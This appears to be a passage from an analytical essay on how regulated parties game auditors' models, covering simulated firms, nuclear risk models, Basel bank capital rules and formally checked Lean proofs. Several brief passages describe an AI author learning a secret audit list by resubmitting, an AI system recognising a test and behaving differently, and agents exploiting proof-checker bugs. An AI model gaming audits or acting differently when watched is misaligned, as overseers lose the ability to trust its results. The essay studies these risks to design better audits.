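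In another strategy, the firm avoided detection without knowing the dates. The auditor allows for sampling error, so it accepts a gap of up to about 0.03 when a figure covers 1,000 people, and up to about 0.10 when it covers 100. A firm that bases its report on 100 people can therefore exaggerate by 0.05 without being flagged, even if the auditor checks every report. The auditor can solve this by setting a minimum sample size, but it would then also flag honest reports about small groups.

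These results show that secret dates stop one strategy from working. They do not show that firms would become honest, because the simulated firms have no profits to protect and do not change strategy when the auditor catches them. In the eight unchecked reports, the firm that exaggerated every report misled the auditor as much as the firm that knew the schedule did. The simulation also cannot measure how much gaming would shift from timing to sample size, because each firm follows a fixed strategy.

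### Random margins and firms that learn

*When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (Xufeng He, 2026) simulates eighty firms that change strategy as they learn what works best for them. Over 240 periods, they choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the rules require to openly breaking them. One version of the regulator varies its audit margins at random and adds an outcome check, which triggers a review when there are signs of actual harm. The expected number of audits stays the same.

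| Regulator's design | Average harm to consumers |
|---|---|
| Random margins and outcome check | 0.177 |
| Outcome check only | 0.179 |
| Random margins only | 0.197 |

The random margins made almost no difference to harm once the outcome check was in place. Harm was 0.202 under fixed, machine-readable rules with neither random margins nor the outcome check.

The combined design reduced the share of firms using any strategy at or beyond the edge of the rules from 86.8% to 80.2%, but the share shifting to loopholes rose from 11.4% to 12.6%. If that entire increase came from firms giving up other edge strategies, about 15% of the decline in those other strategies was a shift to loopholes. The increase is small and could have other causes, because firms also copy each other.

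In the simulation, vague rules did about as well as the combined design, with average harm of 0.175. This gives only limited support for secrecy, because the simulation assumes that clear rules help firms adapt faster and copy each other's tricks more often. The costs and harms of each strategy are also assumed, not estimated from real firms. The results show what could happen under those assumptions, and the relative sizes of the effects may be quite different in a real industry.

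### Choosing assumption classes at random

Neither simulation tests an auditor that chooses at random which assumption classes to check, but the earlier nuclear example can show how this might work. Suppose the licence applicant, which needs 7 units of shading to pass, values the licence at 40. If the auditor always checks failure rates, the applicant shades the time span and human behaviour instead, at a cost of 32.7. It gains 7.3 and is never caught.

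Now suppose the auditor chooses one of the three classes at random after the applicant has submitted its model, and rejects the model if it finds any shading there. Spreading the shading over all three classes guarantees rejection. The applicant does best by putting all 7 units into failure rates, which costs 24.5 and succeeds two times out of three. Its expected gain falls to 2.2, and a fine of 10 for being caught would make gaming unprofitable. The same fine would have no effect if the auditor always checked failure rates, because the applicant would never pay it.

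This result depends on penalties. The insured operator earns 4 for each unit of shading that survives. If the auditor only corrects the shading it finds, a random check of one class leaves an average of about 3.1 units in the final result, compared with 3 if the auditor always checks failure rates. If the operator must also pay 4 for each unit the auditor finds, the random check leaves only about 1.6. According to Leitner and Williams, Lazear similarly showed in 2006 that when people respond little to penalties, an employer that can monitor only some tasks may do better by announcing which ones.

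Random checks can help even when an author does not intend to game the model. In the earlier example of an AI system drafting plant models, 60% of drafts were sound, 20% wrongly assumed independence and 20% used too short a time span. Only 30% of the sound drafts showed a low enough risk to pass, compared with 90% of the flawed ones. If the auditor also checks each draft for one of the two flaws, chosen at random, it accepts 18 sound drafts out of every 100 and 9 with each flaw. Half of the accepted models are then sound, the same as when it always checks independence and accepts 18 sound drafts and 18 with a short time span. Random checks do better once the developer retrains the system on the accepted drafts, so that half of its new drafts are sound. Out of the next 200 drafts, an auditor using random checks accepts 30 sound ones and 45 flawed ones, so 40% of the accepted models are sound.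 An auditor that checks only independence accepts 30 sound ones and 90 flawed ones, so only 25% are sound. Random checks catch some drafts with each flaw, so training does not concentrate all the errors in one class.

### What an author learns from repeated audits

A secret check becomes less useful with every audit if it stays the same. For example, a bank that sees its own results and those of its competitors can start to estimate the regulator's model from them. Niepmann and Stebunovs did something similar as outsiders when they estimated European banks' models from published loss rates. Publishing fewer results would slow this, but would also make the test harder for investors and researchers to judge.

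An author that can resubmit its model may learn a secret list quickly. Suppose the auditor always checks the same one of the eight assumption classes but does not reveal which. The author shades four classes and submits the model. If the auditor rejects it, the checked class is among those four, and otherwise it is among the other four. Each submission halves the possibilities, so the author can identify the class after three. An AI system could do this in minutes if the auditor's check were automatic.

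Drawing a new class to check for every submission prevents this kind of learning, but the author can keep resubmitting. If the author shades four of the eight classes, each submission has a 50% chance of passing, so it takes two attempts on average. The auditor can respond by limiting resubmissions, charging for rejected models or checking every class after the first rejection. It could also keep the same randomly drawn class for all versions of one model, but the author could then search for that class by shading half of the remaining candidates each time.

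### A class missing from the auditor's list

A random draw can select only from the classes the auditor has thought to list. Suppose the licence applicant can also shade its independence assumptions, at the same cost as shading failure rates, but independence is not on the list. The applicant still needs 7 units and values the licence at 40, and the fine for being caught is 10.

| Audit | Shading of independence | Total shading | Cost of shading |
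|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 7 | 8.9 |
| Always checks failure rates | 4 | 7 | 14 |
| Checks one listed class at random | 7 | 7 | 24.5 |

The random audit pushes all the gaming into the missing class, where it is certain to go undetected. The result is as misleading as with no audit. The random audit still has some value because it makes gaming more expensive. An applicant that valued the licence at only 20 would give up under the random audit, but would continue if the auditor always checked failure rates.

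When European regulators replaced the old car emissions test, they randomly checked for understated figures, which left a gap because carmakers gained from overstating their figures on the new test.

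## Can an audit limit gaming without checking every assumption?

An auditor with an incomplete list of assumption classes may still be able to reduce the gain from gaming, whichever assumptions the model's author skews. It can compare the model's predictions with later outcomes, limit the reward for a favourable result, write its own model, or assume the worst about anything the author has not justified. In mathematics, a computer can also reduce everything a proof takes for granted to a list that a person can read.

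### Comparing predictions with losses

An outcome check can expose a false assumption even if the auditor does not know which one is false, because all the assumptions feed into the same prediction. Regulators have required such a check, called backtesting, for banks' trading models since the 1990s. Each day the model produces a value at risk, a loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A year of 250 trading days should have an average of 2.5 days with larger losses, called exceptions. Under the Basel rules of 1996, up to four exceptions in a year leave the bank's required capital for trading risk unchanged. The requirement rises from the fifth exception and is a third higher at the tenth.

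| How often losses really exceed the stated figure | Expected exceptions in a year | Chance of four or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of days (accurate model) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 2% of days | 5 | 44% |
| 3% of days | 7.5 | 13% |
| 5% of days | 12.5 | Under 1% |

The last column assumes that exceptions occur independently, but in practice they cluster in crises. Even so, it shows that backtesting leaves room for modest gaming but very little for extreme gaming.

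Banks have both overstated and understated their risk under this check. In *Do Banks Overstate Their Value-at-Risk?* (2008), Pérignon, Deng and Wang examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. Accurate models would have produced about 74 exceptions, but the banks had two. In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), however, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng found that banks had more exceptions in the quarter after their capital fell, which suggests that they understated risk when they most needed lower capital requirements. A penalty that arrives months later may not deter a bank that is already short of capital.

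Backtesting also gives a bank a reason to influence which outcomes its model is tested against. *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management* (Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, 2011) found that most banks tested their models against trading results that included fees and commissions. This steady income makes large losses look smaller, so a poor model can pass without the bank changing any of its assumptions.

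A bank can also take risks that barely affect the check. Suppose it sells insurance against a market crash and loses €1 billion on one day in 500. That is too rare to affect a 1% threshold, and when the crash comes it counts as a single exception. Partly for this reason, the newest Basel rules base capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, though they still backtest value at risk. The expected shortfall then depends on how often the bank assumes crashes happen, which cannot be estimated reliably from a few years of trading.

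Outcome checks are weakest for events that must never happen. Suppose an operator claims that the yearly probability of a serious accident is below 1 in 10,000. If the true probability were exactly that, the chance of n years without an accident would be (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n reaches about 30,000. An auditor who wants 95% confidence therefore needs about 30,000 system-years without an accident. The world's roughly 400 power reactors would take 75 years to accumulate that many, assuming they are all equally safe. If one accident happened in that time, the auditor would need about 47,000 system-years in total.

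Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without human help, it probably fails less than once per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of passing that test, so 95% confidence would take about three million miles without a failure. They also warn that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently during it, which would make its test results poor evidence of how it behaves in real use.

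An auditor can instead count more frequent events, such as the failures of single valves. Estimating accident risk from those failures requires assumptions such as independence, and an author who expects the auditor to count valve failures has the most to gain by skewing those assumptions. On-board fuel meters avoided this problem because they recorded the same quantity that the official figure predicted.

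### Limiting the total benefit

Under the Basel output floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5% of the figure calculated with the supervisor's standardised weights, whatever its own models produce. If the standardised figure is €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. With an 8% capital requirement, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion, and choosing still more favourable assumptions would not reduce that amount.

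The supervisor does not have to know how the bank arrived at €50 billion. But a bank with safe loans and an accurate figure of €50 billion needs as much capital as one that got the same figure by gaming its model. A bank whose accurate figure is €95 billion can also understate it by almost a quarter before reaching the floor.

A limit like this can stop a new check from reducing total shading. The insured nuclear operator in the earlier example shaded failure rates, time span and human behaviour by 4, 2 and 1 units. If the insurer caps its discount at the value of 3 units, the operator shades the three classes by about 1.7, 0.9 and 0.4 instead. If the auditor then prevents it from shading failure rates, the operator raises the other two to 2 and 1, and the total is still 3. The same check caused no displacement without the cap, but with the cap, all the shading removed from failure rates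 moves to the other two classes. The cap does reduce total shading from 7 to 3, but adding the check on failure rates doesn't reduce it further.

The leverage ratio is a cruder limit that uses no risk weights at all. It requires capital of at least 3% of everything a bank holds or has committed to. The two limits have fared differently in Europe and the United States:

| | Output floor | Leverage ratio |
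|---|---|---|
| EU | 55% in 2026, rising in steps to 72.5% in 2030 | 3%, with an addition for the largest banks |
| UK | Due to start on 1 January 2027 and reach 72.5% in 2030 | 3.25%, leaving out deposits at the central bank |
| US | None in the proposed rules | 3%, with an addition for the largest banks that regulators reduced in November 2025 |

The largest US banks have had to calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, once with their own models and once with standardised weights, and meet the stricter result. In March 2026, regulators proposed a single method. Banks would stop using their own models for credit risk and for operational risk, which covers losses from fraud and failed systems, but could still use them for trading risk (Jones Day, *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I*, 2026). Bowman, the Fed's vice chair, told Congress on 1 December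 that she expected a final vote that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

For trading risk, the proposal uses the standardised figure as a cap instead of a floor. If the standardised figure is 100, the effect is:

| Figure from the bank's model | With a 72.5% floor | With the proposed US cap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 120 | 120 | 100 |

Under a cap, a bank's own model can lower its capital requirement but never raise it above the standardised figure, which makes gaming more attractive. Barr (2026) criticises this reversal in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* and voted against the proposal.

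The banks' defence is that the standardised weights for trading are far too high, which would make any floor based on them too high as well. Their trade associations told regulators that these weights would raise risk-weighted assets for trading by 89%, compared with 30% if banks combined them with internal models, according to FindKnowDo's *Industry Groups Ask Regulators to "Recalibrate" Basel III Rule Proposal*. The total with internal models would be about 69% of the standardised total, so a 72.5% floor on trading risk alone would bind only slightly.

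Leverage limits give banks a different reason to take risks. Ignoring differences in what counts as capital, a bank with an average risk weight of 20% needs €1.60 of capital per €100 of assets under the risk-based rule but €3 under the leverage ratio. It could replace safe assets with riskier ones until its average risk weight reached 37.5% without increasing its required capital.

Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2020), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, found that large US banks subject to a new leverage rule moved into riskier, higher-yielding assets compared with other banks. The shift began when regulators completed the rule in 2014, although the rule did not take effect until 2018. The banks bought riskier securities and did not merely sell safe ones. Yet the study found no increase in the banks' overall risk, apparently because they also had more capital. *The Leverage Ratio,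 Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, by Acosta-Smith, Grill and Lang, similarly found that the added capital at EU banks outweighed the added risk, and that highly leveraged banks became less likely to get into difficulty.

These studies support a leverage limit as a backstop, even though banks partly offset it. But they measure real risk, so they cannot show whether the limit led banks to game their models less.

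Relaxing one limit can also make another rule easier to exploit. In *Statement on Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio Final Rule*, Barr (2025) calculates that the November 2025 change to the leverage limit cut capital requirements for the largest banks' main subsidiaries by $219 billion. He later estimated that, because of this change, the March 2026 proposals would lower those subsidiaries' requirements by a further 2.3 percentage points. Lower risk weights would have reduced their requirements less while the stricter leverage limit applied.

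Europe's output floor depends partly on banks' own estimates. Under a temporary EU rule, a bank can apply a 65% risk weight instead of 100% to a company without a credit rating if the bank estimates the company's yearly probability of default at 0.5% or less. This rule is part of the standardised calculation used to set the floor, so a bank that understates default probabilities can lower the floor as well as its own model's result. Behn and colleagues found that German banks understated default probabilities most in this low range.

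### Letting the auditor write the model

If the auditor writes the model, the company being audited can no longer choose the assumptions, but it usually still supplies the inputs. Under the US proposal, loans to companies of good credit quality would get a 65% risk weight, and the regulators expect about 53% of the largest banks' corporate lending to qualify. American law does not let regulators rely on credit rating agencies to judge credit quality, so the bank judges it. If other companies keep the present 100% weight, rating a borrower as good quality cuts the capital required for a $100 loan from $8 to $5.20.

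Banks can also change their inputs on the day regulators measure them. The Fed adds a surcharge to the capital requirements of the eight US banks considered systemically important worldwide, based partly on their size and their links to other financial firms. It has measured several of these inputs at the end of the year, which gives a bank a reason to shrink briefly in December. The 2026 proposal would use averages over the year instead, a change that Barr supports. Regulators could propose this simple fix because they knew which inputs banks had reason to adjust.

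The other response is to lobby over the model. In 2023, US regulators proposed new capital rules that would have raised requirements for the largest banks by about 19%. The regulators received more than 350 comment letters, and the industry ran a coordinated campaign against the plan, according to R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). Regulators then considered an increase of 9%, Banking Dive reports. The 2026 version would raise requirements by about 1.4% on its own, but lower them by 4.8% when combined with changes to the surcharge and the stress tests.

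It is hard to say how much of this retreat the lobbying caused. R Street, a think tank that favours the cuts, attributes much of the retreat to politics and to Bowman replacing Barr as vice chair in 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) says it judged each requirement on its merits and did not work backwards from a target. Some of the industry's criticisms may also be correct. A joint letter published in June by the Financial Services Forum (2026) argued that parts of the rules count the same risk twice, which would be a mistake if true. But the regulated banks have the best data on such questions and little reason to point out mistakes that lower their requirements.

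R Street also objects to the design itself, arguing that regulators cannot calculate the right amount of capital better than markets can, and that a standard model merely moves the guesswork to the regulator. The second point is true, and a regulator's guess is also worse in one way, because it applies to every bank at once. If the model makes one kind of loan look too safe, every bank has a reason to make more of those loans. Markets are a doubtful substitute, though, because depositors with government insurance have little reason to care how risky their bank is.

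An auditor also needs enough staff to build the model and keep it up to date. Barr says the Fed has cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%. A regulator of advanced AI systems would have a harder task, because it would have to model surroundings that the developer knows better than it does.

### Assuming the worst

An auditor could instead accept the author's model but replace every unjustified assumption with its worst case. In the two-valve example, where each valve fails with probability 0.001, assuming independence gives a joint probability of one in a million. If the author offers no evidence for independence, the auditor assumes that every failure disables both valves:

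P(both fail) = (0 × 0.001)² + 1 × 0.001 = 0.001

This is a thousand times the claimed figure. The author gains nothing by not disclosing shared causes, and the auditor does not have to prove that any exist. Whether the result is useful depends on how safe the system has to be.

| Highest acceptable probability of joint failure | Does the worst case pass? | What the author has to show about shared causes |
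|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | Yes | Nothing |
| 1 in 10,000 | No | They account for less than about 10% of a valve's failures |
| 1 in a million | No | They never occur |

Caution leads to a sensible request at 1 in 10,000, but at one in a million no amount of evidence would be enough. At 1 in 10,000, the author could meet the request with 29 recorded valve failures, none of which had a shared cause. If 10% of valve failures truly had a shared cause, such a record would occur less than 5% of the time.

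A cautious guarantee is useless if it comes out the same for a safe design and a dangerous one. Under the worst case, two valves fail with probability 0.001, the same as one valve, so the operator has no reason to install the second. The problem grows when an audit combines several worst cases. If five assumptions each make the result ten times worse, the estimate rises by a factor of 100,000, even if the five could never go wrong together.

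For some assumptions, the only natural worst case is disaster. Dalrymple and colleagues want a world model to cover all the relevant future effects of an AI system and, "if feasible", to overstate the possible harm. In their example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, an auditor who assumes that any unfamiliar sequence could be toxic would approve only a system that rejects every such sequence. The guarantee would be valid, but nobody could use the system for new research.

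The worst assumption may also depend on the accident. A relief valve that sticks shut is dangerous if pressure is rising, but one that sticks open can drain a reactor's coolant, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979. The auditor therefore has to test both possibilities instead of assuming one is worse.

A moderate default avoids some of these drawbacks. If the auditor assumed that 10% of failures have a shared cause unless the author showed otherwise, the joint probability would be about 0.0001, which is a hundred times the claimed figure instead of a thousand times. But 10% is not a worst case, and the true share is higher in some plants. Ma and Kvarfordt estimated the share at about 15% for the screens that filter intake water.

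The Basel rules for trading contain a default of this kind. If a bank lacks enough price data for one of the risks in its model, it must hold extra capital for that risk, which gives it a reason to find better data. The US proposal would reduce this penalty, according to Barr. It would also give all securitisations (bundles of loans sold to investors) a favourable treatment that Basel reserves for those that meet standards of structure and transparency. A bank would then no longer have to show that a securitisation meets those standards. Regulated parties can evidently lobby against a strict default as well as against a model.

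Where the default remains in place, gaming is likely to move to the evidence. The author will look for the weakest study that the auditor accepts as a justification, or for an expert willing to vouch for the assumption. The auditor must then examine justifications instead of assumptions, which is easier only if there are few justifications. The auditor also has to notice an assumption before treating it as unjustified, which is harder when the assumption is unstated, as when a model leaves out earthquakes and so assumes they never happen.

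### A list short enough to read

Mathematical proofs come closer to having a closed list of assumptions. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to read those lines to trust the result. A false or unstated assumption in the middle of the proof would make the check fail.

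A person still has to check the axioms the proof starts from and the statement it ends with. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, which are basic rules of logic and set-like reasoning. The two-line statement is that every number s at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, apart from the negative even integers and the excluded point s = 1.

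The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day after its release. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library, where experts had examined it. Volunteers put it in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code, and two programs confirmed that the proof established exactly that statement. Sutherland also compared more than 8,000 Mathlib files with the official copies, which would have exposed any change to a definition. One independent checker took 28 minutes to check the whole proof, and another took just over three.

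This arrangement leaves the author almost no choice. Alpöge wrote neither the axioms nor the statement, and no shortcut in the 17 million lines could have made an invalid step acceptable. Any gaming would have to target the statement or the checkers.

In other proofs, the weaker point is the statement being proved. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number. The post also examines a collection of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, so this was not deception, but a reader who saw only that the code passed could easily have been misled.

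A statement can also be too long to check easily. Another AI-written proof classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a large part of algebra. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of all the most unusual groups. The Riemann hypothesis could be stated briefly only because mathematicians had already defined the zeta function in Mathlib. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) counts over 100,000 definitions in Mathlib, from more than 700 contributors. Many people use these definitions in other proofs, so there is a good chance that someone will notice a mistake.

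Translation from ordinary language creates a similar gap. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof that came with it. The Lean theorem is still proved, but the check does not show that the written argument is correct. They also prove that no computer program can resolve every possible ambiguity in mathematical writing. This limit applies to translating arbitrary texts, and an expert can still read a two-line statement correctly.

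The checkers have failed too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. It exploited a bug in Lean's kernel and also passed an independent checker called nanoda. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had different bugs, and that nanoda's developers had fixed theirs a week earlier. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report of the kernel bug.

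Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason for scepticism. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Within days, an AI system at OpenAI helped to find several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them, which partly answers him. By October, Lean also came with con-leche, a checker whose design has been verified by a proof. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, notes that users must still trust the set theory behind that proof and the software that runs the checker. A second version in another programming language reduces the risk from that software.

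Some shared causes of failure are still possible. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, wrote con-leche under close human supervision, and Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a version for programmers. Alpöge also found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The older checkers don't have this link to Claude, which is a good reason to keep using them. Breitner, con-leche's creator, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

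Using Lean for a safety model would help an auditor find the model's assumptions. To prove that two valves fail together with probability one in a million, the author would have to state independence as a premise or build it into a definition, because the result does not follow from the failure rates alone. An auditor could then find that assumption and ask for evidence. As with a theorem about numbers, Lean would make the list of assumptions inside the model complete.

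A formal proof could not guarantee that the model includes everything that might affect the valves. A definition completely specifies the zeta function, but a bad batch of grease can disable a real valve even if the author never considered grease. The author could add a short, readable premise that nothing outside the model affects the valves. The proof checker's kernel would accept that premise without evidence, however, and an auditor could establish it only by examining the plant and everything that might reach it.
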